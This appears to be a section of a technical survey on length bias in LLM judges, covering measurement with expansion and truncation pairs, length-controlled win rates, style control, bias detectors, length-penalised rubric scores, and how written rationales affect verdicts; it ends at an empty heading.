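Four of the five judges did better when the correct solution was the shorter one. A test that only paired correct short solutions with wrong long ones would have made these four look robust, even though they lean toward short solutions. For this reason, *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, as well as the reverse. The benchmark also has a set of harder items in which the correct answer is always the short one. These are useful as a stress test, but they would distort any overall accuracy figure, because a judge that preferred short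 answers would do well on them.

LB can understate a judge's bias when the items are easy, because the judge makes few mistakes. According to Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly on 95.6% of the items in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. If the correct answer were the longer one in half of the items, the model's LB could not exceed 9 points, but it might still choose the padded answer whenever two answers were equally good. LB also compares only two groups of pairs, so it can miss a preference that appears only when the difference in length is large. Saito and colleagues recommend also plotting accuracy against the difference in length.

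To measure how often length overturns a correct verdict, researchers can lengthen only the worse answer. *BiasScope* did this on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The edit roughly doubled the length of the worse answers, and the error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 34.7% to 65.7% for Mistral-7B. Cutting the lengthened answers back to about their original length reduced the error rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. Both judges are small open models, and the lengthening model may have improved some answers instead of just padding them. But accidental corrections probably explain little of the increase, because a check of similar edits on another benchmark found that the share of pairs in which both answers reached the same result rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

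The third measure is the length coefficient of a regression, which can use ordinary pairs:

P(judge picks A) = σ(α + β·d + γ·q)

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the length of answer A minus the length of answer B in hundreds of words, and q is the difference in quality, taken from human ratings or known correctness. α captures a preference for one position, γ the effect of quality and β the effect of length. With β = 0.5, no preference for position and equal quality, an answer that is 100 words longer wins 62% of the time, which corresponds to b = +0.24. Saito and colleagues' three tasks suggest that one coefficient may not fit every question, and a straight-line term will miss a preference that levels off or reverses. The larger weakness is q. If the quality ratings are poor, or absent, β will absorb whatever else makes longer answers better. (Dubois and colleagues use a regression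 for a different purpose, to correct win rates.)

### Why truncation pairs are needed

Expansion pairs alone can't distinguish a judge that picks at random from one that assesses content carefully and gives padding no credit, since both get b = 0. A negative b may only mean that the judge penalizes repetition. Truncation pairs separate these cases because their longer answer is better.

| How the judge decides | b on expansion pairs | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
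|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | +1 | 100% |
| Always prefers the shorter answer | −1 | 0% |
| Picks at random | about 0 | about 50% |
| Judges content and gives padding no credit | about 0 | near 100% |
| Judges content and marks padding down | negative | near 100% |

The control works less well for a judge with a positive b. A judge that scores only by length will choose the complete answer every time, and so will a judge that favors completeness but also somewhat favors padding. Distinguishing the two requires pairs in which the longer answer is worse, such as the wrong but lengthened answers in *BiasScope*.

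### Results for five judges

Soumik used both expansion and truncation pairs. The expansion pairs came from 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length at a sentence boundary. The next table shows the results with the plain prompt. The intervals are calculated here from the scores, assuming the judges returned no ties.

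| Judge | b on 50 expansion pairs | 95% interval | Accuracy on 25 truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.19 to +0.69 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.15 to +0.65 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to +0.51 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to +0.24 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to +0.16 | 100% |

These figures come from the appendix table that separates expansion from truncation pairs. Parts of the paper's text contradict the table. For instance, one of the main claims refers to a negative score on expansion pairs "across all models", but the table has three clearly positive scores. This report uses the table because it agrees with the abstract and the more detailed discussion of the results.

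To see where the intervals come from, treat each pair as +1, 0 or −1. If t is the share of ties and n the number of pairs, the standard error of b is

SE = √((1 − t − b²)/n)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no ties, the standard error is √((1 − 0.24²)/50), about 0.137. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.27 around +0.24, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.51. The judge may have a strong preference for longer answers or none at all. Ties would narrow the interval. If half the verdicts had been ties, it would run from +0.06 to +0.42.

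Only Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a preference that chance would rarely produce. Claude Sonnet 4's score is well within sampling error of zero, although Soumik describes the model as preferring concise answers. There is better evidence that Llama and Claude differ. Their scores are 0.56 apart, with a margin of error of about 0.37 if we treat the scores as independent, so the two judges very probably respond differently to the same pairs.

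The accuracies on truncation pairs are also imprecise. Even 25 correct choices out of 25 are compatible with a true rate as low as 87%, so Llama's 22 out of 25 does not show that it is worse than the others. The complete answer was also always in position A, so a judge that always picked A would have scored 100%. The five judges probably did not do this, since they showed little preference for either position on identical answers, but randomising the order would have ruled it out.

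The judges might react differently to padding from a source other than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik's score also includes the 16 pairs where the expansion came out shorter than the original, and in those pairs a preference for the longer answer was not a preference for padding. The runs date from April to June 2025, and the companies behind these judges have released several newer models since, so the results are more useful as an example of how to run the test than as a guide to choosing a judge in late 2026.

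A new test should be larger. With no ties and b near zero, the margin of a 95% interval is about 1.96/√n, where n is the number of pairs. A margin of 0.1 takes about 384 pairs, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,540. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts but not n, so the standard error should be calculated from each pair's average over the two orders. Five padded versions of one answer are not five independent pairs either. In that case, one can estimate the uncertainty in b by resampling whole questions, with all their pairs, many times and seeing how much b varies.

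### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, including all five of Soumik's. To measure length bias, they computed the correlation between the difference in length of the two answers and the judge's verdict over 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They suggest that validation of judges no longer needs to emphasise verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts. However, they tested only one prompt and do not claim that the bias has disappeared in general.

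The five shared judges had correlations between 0.0009 and 0.0035. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the highest b in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest b, had a correlation of 0.0035. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so these differences are too small to rank the judges.

Both sets of results can be correct because they concern different pairs. Soumik's two answers had nearly the same content, so length was one of the few things that could decide the verdict. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ in quality, so a judge usually has better grounds for its choice. Suppose that 80% of natural pairs have a clear winner and that a judge always picks it. The winner is the longer answer in half of these pairs. In the remaining 20%, the answers are equally good and the judge prefers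 the longer one with b = +0.24. Over all pairs, it chooses the longer answer 52.4% of the time, and the correlation between its verdict and which answer is longer is about 0.05.

Norman and colleagues also worked under different conditions. They used their own prompt and switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in models that have it. Either could affect how a judge treats length.

Still, dilution of this kind does not easily produce correlations as low as 0.001. Such low correlations are also hard to reconcile with other findings on MT-Bench. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) examined the original verdicts and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and the human annotators. The 21 judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not called a tie. If people on MT-Bench tend to choose longer answers, judges that mostly agree with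 them should show some correlation with length too, even if they have no bias. The two analyses may measure different things, since a correlation with win rates can arise because better models write longer answers. But that would normally produce some correlation in the individual comparisons as well.

A mistake in mapping verdicts from one answer order to the other could also produce values this small. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers to the judge in both orders. Call the answer shown first A and the second B. If A is 80 words longer, a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks A. When the order is swapped, A is 80 words shorter and the judge picks B. If an analysis translates the second verdict back to the original order but does not reverse the sign of the length difference, the two cases cancel, and every judge ends up with a correlation near zero, whether or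 not it is biased. The paper does not show that this happened, and its definition of the measure does not specify which order the verdict and the length difference refer to. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, so others will be able to check.

They also suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models. The audit is weak evidence for a decline, because it did not test any judge from 2023 on the same measure. Its oldest models, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o, date from spring 2024 and also scored below 0.01. The audit is therefore not a good enough reason to skip the expansion pairs before training a model on a judge's labels, because the padding a model can learn in training is more like Soumik's pairs than like MT-Bench.

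### Auditing labels already collected

Often the judge's labels already exist, and the easiest statistic to compute from them is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer. Feedback Forensics, a web application for examining preference data, reports this share, the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers, and the share of pairs in which the first answer won.

A large dataset gives a precise estimate of how often a judge chooses the longer answer. If the longer answer won 60% of 10,000 independent comparisons, the 95% interval would be about 59% to 61%. However precise it is, this share does not measure bias, and neither does a raw correlation between length and score. A share of 50% does not prove that the judge is fair either. If the longer answers in a dataset were mostly worse, a fair judge would choose them less than half the time, so a judge that chose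 them half the time could be favouring length.

Comparing judges on the same pairs is more informative. If one judge chooses the longer answer in 68% of pairs and another in 55%, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference, because both judges compared the same answers. Human labels for a sample of the pairs can serve the same purpose, although people may share the bias. It also helps to break these percentages down by the difference in length, because a judge that favours the longer answer only when it is at least twice as long presents a different problem from one that favours any extra sentence.

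Feedback Forensics can also test other explanations, such as a preference for lists. A language model labels the pairs again while following one simple rule, for example that the answer in list format is better, and the application checks how well this reproduces the stored labels. It computes

strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs to which the rule applies. If a rule applies to 80% of pairs and reproduces 60% of their labels, its strength is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. A rule about lists that scores much higher than one about length would suggest looking at formatting first. The two often occur together, though, and a model that applies the rules can make mistakes of its own.

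An audit depends on what the pipeline stored. Many preference datasets keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, without their original order, so nobody can later check whether the judge favored one position. Answer order can also distort evaluation. Norman and colleagues note that the standard loader for RewardBench puts every preferred answer first, so the correct label is always A. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, is then zero for every judge, however accurate. Storing the original order, the exact prompt and the model version with each label is easy.

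If the judge is still available, one can test whether added length alone changes its verdicts by taking a random sample of the stored pairs, padding the losing answer in each without adding content, and running the judge again in both orders. Some verdicts will change by chance, so one also reruns the unpadded pairs as a baseline. If the previously losing answers win noticeably more often with padding than without it in the new runs, length has probably affected the stored labels too, and the difference roughly indicates how many close verdicts it could have decided.

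## Correcting scores and comparisons for length

Many judges are commercial models, so their users cannot retrain them to remove a length bias, but they can change the judge's input or adjust its output. Some of these corrections give a fairer average score for each model being judged, while others try to change individual verdicts. A developer who wants to train on the verdicts needs the second kind.

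### Regression on existing verdicts

To compute AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression is

P(judge prefers m's answer) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.

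In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off towards 1 or −1, so each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this particular model vary with length.

In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. This term accounts for variation between instructions that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise, but it does not correct for length.

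Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the published scores of the others.

To get the controlled win rate, they set Δ to zero, as if both answers had the same length. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the win rate is the average of the remaining predictions:

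length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Suppose a model's strength is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, which gives a raw win rate of 69%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to σ(0.2), or 55%. The model is a little better than the baseline, but most of its lead came from length. If its answers were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its raw win rate would be 40%.

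To test the method, Dubois and colleagues used the concise and detailed prompts described earlier on several models:

| Model | Raw: concise → detailed | Length-controlled: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

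For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap shrank from 41 points to 10. For the older GPT-4, it shrank only from 14 points to 12, a smaller change relative to that model's higher controlled win rates. Part of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model trying to be brief can leave out something useful.

The controlled win rates also agreed more closely with human votes. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The human votes are also biased.

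A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting every bad answer down to a few characters and leaving the good ones at normal length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled win rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. This reduced the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

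Two simpler corrections did slightly worse overall. The first averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but the same trick raised the corrected score by 40.8 points. The second divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96 and resisted the trick better than the regression did, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate: for instance, two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

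### Models that never write short answers

The regression can estimate how length affects a model's results only if the model's answers vary in length relative to the baseline's. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check this. They call the requirement positivity, a term from causal inference. Estimating a treatment's effect requires both treated and untreated cases of every kind, which here means both long and short answers from every model.

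For example, suppose all of a model's answers are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Then tanh(Δ/s) is between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is nearly constant. A strength of 0.2 with φ = 0.8 predicts win rates between 72.5% and 73.1%, and a strength of 0.99 with φ = 0 predicts 72.9% throughout. An evaluator could not distinguish these two explanations with any realistic number of comparisons, but the controlled win rate is 55% under the first and 73% under the second. The penalty on φ favours the second, so the model's score still includes the benefit of length.

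D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in one of their own experiments. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on answers from a stronger model, its answers became 1,883 characters longer on average and its controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. Its accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, rose by at most 2.5 points on one version of the benchmark and 5.1 on another. The same model, trained differently, improved more on both versions of MixEval-Hard but gained only 5.1 points in controlled win rate, and its answers grew by just 520 characters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks test different abilities and they did not check how often the first fine-tuned model still wrote short answers.

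Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that the error can also go the other way. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions within set word ranges and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 708 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and a length-controlled one of 54.3%. For answers averaging 913 words, the raw rate fell only slightly, to 67.0%, but the controlled rate fell to 36.2%. The longest answers may have been somewhat worse, but a more likely reason for the 18-point drop is that few of them were as short as the baseline's, so the regression had to extrapolate.

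D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its ordinary ones vary too little in length. This supplies the missing data, although a model told to be brief may write differently from one that is naturally brief. It also helps to count how many of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's and how many are longer, because the controlled win rate is mostly guesswork if nearly all fall on one side.

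### Matching lengths before judging

Another option is to give the judge answers of similar length, as AdapAlpaca does. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400 words, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each answer from the model under test with the reference in the same length range, and the benchmark then calculates the win rate in the usual way.

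To test this, they compared GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts with those of 25 people who work in technology and know language models well. The answers came from the concise and detailed prompts described earlier and from the one, called "quality" here, that also asked for relevance and logic.

| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
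|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge and people differed by about one point on matched pairs, while the length-controlled win rates differed from people's choices by 7 to 24 points on ordinary pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because length affects human preferences too.

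This comparison is an unfair test of the regression, because people saw the ordinary pairs with their differences in length, and the regression is meant to remove the effect of those differences. If the aim were to reproduce people's choices on ordinary pairs, the raw win rate would be the best of the three and no correction would be needed.

A fairer test compares the controlled win rate with people's choices on matched pairs. For the detailed prompt, the two differ by only 2 points. For the quality prompt, people still preferred the model's answers in 58.9% of matched pairs, but the regression gave a controlled win rate of 49.4%, which would imply that the prompt made no improvement.

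The result for the quality prompt supports a more general objection that the regression removes merit along with bias. If a model's longer answers contain more useful facts and the judge rewards those facts, φ will include that reward, and setting the length term to zero will remove some of the credit for them. A 120-word ice answer that explains hydrogen bonds gets the same deduction as the padded one, because the regression uses only their length.

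Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long, which may be the wrong comparison for a user who wants thorough answers. But the correction brought the ranking of real models closer to human votes, which suggests that it removed more bias than merit overall. Publishing the raw and controlled win rates together shows readers how much the results depend on this assumption.

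Matching also has problems. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a reference four times as long. That may be one reason the concise answers still lost most of their matched comparisons. Writing to a set length can also make a reference better or worse. Models that write at different lengths are compared with different references, so their win rates are not based on the same standard.

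Matching is most useful for comparing two versions of one model. Hu and colleagues tested the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The training lengthened answers from roughly 200 words to 280. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, which matches answers for length, so most of the improvement was not due to length. The smallest model gained 4.7 and 3.2 points.

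### Style control for human votes

Leaderboards that rely on human votes face the same problem. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models with a regression in which each model has a strength and the difference between two strengths predicts the winner. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced style control, which adds features of the answers to the regression:

P(A wins) = σ(X·β + Z·γ)

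In the regression, X identifies the two competing models, β contains the models' strengths, Z describes the style of their answers, and γ contains the effect of each style feature. The features are length and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and list items. Once the regression has estimated γ, ranking the models by β takes style into account.

According to Arena, length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the latest version of ChatGPT for first place on hard prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

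In this regression, γ is the same for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates φ for each one separately. This makes positivity less of a problem, because the regression can estimate the effect of length from votes on other models even if one model always writes long answers. But it assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, so a model that fills its long answers with useful content gets the same deduction per word as one that pads them.

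Style control is no longer unique to Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes another leaderboard based on human votes that corrects for length, markdown and loading time. Arena's method also continues to change. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, all changes since September 2025 go into a public log, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries up to October 2026. The log is worth checking before comparing Arena scores from different dates, because turning style control on or off can change a model's rank even when people's preferences stay the same.

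### Telling the judge to ignore length

The easiest way to correct individual verdicts is to tell the judge to ignore length, as the default template of Zheng and colleagues does. There is little evidence that this helps much. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-70B on 500 pairs in which the correct answer was much shorter than the wrong one. Telling the judge to avoid specific biases raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%, a gain of seven pairs.

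A different judge or a better instruction might produce a larger effect. The judge may also start to ignore useful detail. Anyone who adds such an instruction should therefore rerun both the expansion pairs and the truncation pairs.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to detect bias in a judge's verdicts. After the judge has chosen an answer, this detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes out its reasoning and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads this reasoning and chooses again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or the number of rounds reaches a set limit.

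To create training examples for length bias, Yang and colleagues paired correct worked solutions to GSM8K math problems with wrong solutions of similar length. They then cut the correct solutions down to their final answers, about 2 tokens (words or word fragments) compared with 139 for the wrong solutions. If a judge was right about an original pair but wrong about the shortened one, they labelled its second verdict as biased. A larger model wrote an explanation for each verdict, and they kept the explanations that reached the right label. They did the same for three other biases and trained detectors of several sizes on the resulting examples.

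With a detector of 8 billion parameters, the accuracy of eight judges on the shortened pairs rose by an average of 37.2 points:

| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.2% | 92.0% |

These gains are impressive, but they do not show that the detector removes length bias in particular. The shortened answer also omits the working, and a judge may reasonably rate a bare number lower for that reason.

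The result for Llama 3.1-8B also suggests that the detector does more than remove a bias. With the detector, the judge was right about 92% of the shortened pairs, but it was right about both the original and the shortened version of a problem only 44% of the time. It was therefore right about at most 52% of the original pairs. Removing a length bias should restore a judge's accuracy to its level on pairs of similar length, not raise it 40 points above that. The detector was probably identifying the correct answer and passing it to the judge.

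This is still useful if the detector is right, but the detector is partly a second judge, so its own errors and biases can affect the labels. Yang and colleagues checked for one obvious bias by testing the detector on problems where the longer answer was always correct. The detector remained accurate, while a version trained without written reasoning got every problem wrong.

The benefits were much smaller on pairs from other benchmarks. In tests of verbosity bias, the same detector raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench. It made some judges less accurate, including Llama 3.1-405B, which fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench. With a 14-billion-parameter detector, the averages were 79.2% on LLMBar and 77.3% on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter version costs about $0.0024 per item, or $24 for 10,000 labels.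 The need to test the detector on answers from one's own pipeline is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Length-adjusted rubric scores

When a judge grades answers against a rubric, a longer answer can score higher even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because it has more chances to mention something on the list. The judge may not be biased at all, so correcting for length here means changing how the answers are scored.

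OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a later medical benchmark, deducts points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes the formula:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here, s is the rubric score as a fraction and ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains points. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of harder questions, with a penalty of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters.

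*InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts each answer's score for length, averages the adjusted scores, and only then limits the result to the range from 0 to 100. Limiting each answer's score before averaging would remove the bonus for a short, perfect answer and cancel the penalty for a long answer with no points.

The adjustment can change which model ranks first. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3 with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.2 with answers averaging about 1,700. These figures imply that KMed-31B led before the adjustment, by about 41.7 to 38.9. Any penalty above roughly 1.2 points per 1,000 characters would have reversed the order. Whether that is fair depends on what KMed-31B's extra text contains, which the formula does not take into account.

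Developers also adapt their systems to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system of several cooperating models that its developers instructed to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. This cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which by itself reduces the penalty by 4.7 points. If the answers lost only padding, the penalty had its intended effect. But in the developers' data, answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. They attribute this to missing content that the rubric required. A stronger penalty could therefore encourage systems to leave out things a doctor needs to know.

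A benchmark can also estimate the length penalty from its own data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, measured how the score rose with length, and used that slope to adjust the scores of ten models. But asking for detail also changes the content, and the other eight models may respond differently. The paper therefore presents the adjusted scores as a check on how much the results depend on length, not as scores free of its influence. It is sensible to treat the HealthBench adjustment the same way, since no single penalty can be right for both padding and useful detail.

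### Choosing a correction

The length-controlled win rate is a good default for a leaderboard based on a judge's verdicts, as long as each model has written both longer and shorter answers than the baseline. Style control serves the same purpose for human votes. Comparing answers matched for length is a more direct way to find out whether a new version of a model is better or only wordier. In a rubric, a criterion against needless repetition targets padding better than a penalty on every character, although a length-adjusted score is a useful check. A judge used to predict users' choices may need no correction if its preference for length matches theirs.

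Correcting averages for length cannot repair individual labels. In the worked example, the win rate fell from 69% to 55%, so about 14 wins in every 100 comparisons were due to length. The regression does not identify which 14, because its estimate depends on the model, the instruction and the length of the answers, but not on their content.

Storing the controlled probabilities as soft labels would not help either. Without the length term, the probability depends only on the model and the instruction, so a good answer and a bad one from the same model to the same question would get the same label. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging how good the answer is.

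To improve the labels themselves, a developer has to change the comparison or repeat the judgment. The developer can compare answers of similar length, which gives the judge less opportunity to favour the longer one, or use a detector to flag doubtful verdicts for a second judgment, preferably by a person. Neither method eliminates every error, so some developers also correct for length while training the reward model.

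## How writing a rationale changes the verdict

Developers often want reasons from a judge as well as a verdict, because reasons help them audit the labels and can serve as training data. But asking for reasons can change which answer wins, and in some tests it has made judges more likely to reward padding.

### Why the order matters

Each token depends on the text before it, so the written reasons can affect a verdict only when they come first. Call the prompt x, the rationale r and the verdict v, and let ~ mean "is drawn from". A verdict-first judge works in this order:

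v ~ P(v | x), then r ~ P(r | x, v)

A reasoning-first judge reverses it:

r ~ P(r | x), then v ~ P(v | x, r)

Suppose a reasoning-first judge compares the short and padded ice answers and first writes that the padded one explains the point more fully. That sentence is now part of the context, which makes a verdict for the short answer unlikely. If the judge had first written that the padded answer repeats itself, the short answer would probably have won. Either remark would be fair, so whichever one the judge happens to write first can decide the verdict, and a rationale can therefore strengthen or weaken a length bias.

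When a judge writes its rationale after the verdict, the rationale will tend to justify that verdict, whatever caused it.

Many current models also reason before they produce any visible output. If such a model prints its verdict first, the verdict still depends on reasoning that the user may not see. To prevent this, the developer would have to switch off the built-in reasoning, if the provider allows it.

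Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) reported an early measurement of the order effect in *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*. They had language models score dialogues and varied whether the reasons or the score came first. In one comparison, the mean score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. Models have changed a lot since then, so a current judge may show a much smaller gap, but pooling scores from the two orders still requires checking that they agree.

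### How one rationale hides a close decision

A judge's probabilities can show how close a decision was, but writing a rationale first often removes this information. Suppose that a judge would give the padded ice answer a 60% chance of being better if it answered immediately. With a rationale, the same probability is an average over everything the judge might have written:

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r), summed over all rationales r

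Suppose 60% of the rationales a judge could write favour the padded answer, and each leads to a verdict for that answer with probability 0.97. The other 40% favour the short answer, and after one of these the probability of a verdict for the padded answer is 0.05. Averaged over all the rationales, that probability is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.60. But a pipeline normally generates only one rationale, so it records either 0.97 or 0.05, and a close decision looks like a confident one.

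Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this loss of spread in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three small open judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench comparisons where the human raters were unanimous. Each judge was tested both with and without writing a brief explanation before its judgment. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave each possible score or choice, then used either the most likely option or the mean.

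The mean score can distinguish two answers that have the same most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 6 with probability 0.10, a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.35. For a second answer, the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, but the mean is 7.25 for the first and 6.75 for the second.

The next table gives results on RewardBench using the mean. Spread is the average standard deviation of the judge's probabilities, on a scale from 0 (the lowest option) to 1 (the highest).

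| Judge and task | Spread with reasoning | Spread without | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 | 74.2% | 68.6% |

When GPT-4o wrote a rationale before choosing, almost no uncertainty remained in its verdicts. Nearly all of its probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, so they would make poor soft labels.

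Judges that gave scores were usually more accurate without reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of the judge's score distribution, this was true in 30 of 40 cases, though the cases are far from independent because they combine the same four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of items. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and by between 6.6 and 10.6 points for the three small judges. The average gain across all four was 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the most likely score, which is consistent with much of the benefit coming from the extra spread in the score distribution.

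The results were mostly the opposite when judges chose directly between two answers. The small judges usually did better with reasoning, while GPT-4o did better without it on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. The most extreme case was Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for judging, whose accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning. Guessing would score about 50%, so something more specific than shallow judgment must have gone wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost spread.

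The loss of spread affects how length bias enters the labels, although these accuracy figures do not measure that bias. Suppose a judge gives the padded answer a probability of 0.55 in each of 100 expansion pairs. Soft labels would record that slight preference, giving a bias score b of +0.10. If the pipeline keeps only the more likely choice, the padded answer wins all 100 pairs and b is +1. The developer can avoid this by storing the probabilities if the judge writes no rationale, but after a rationale the probabilities are usually too extreme for that to help. Sampling several rationales and averaging the verdicts would recover some of the lost information, but it would take several times as much computation.

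### Step-by-step prompts and padding

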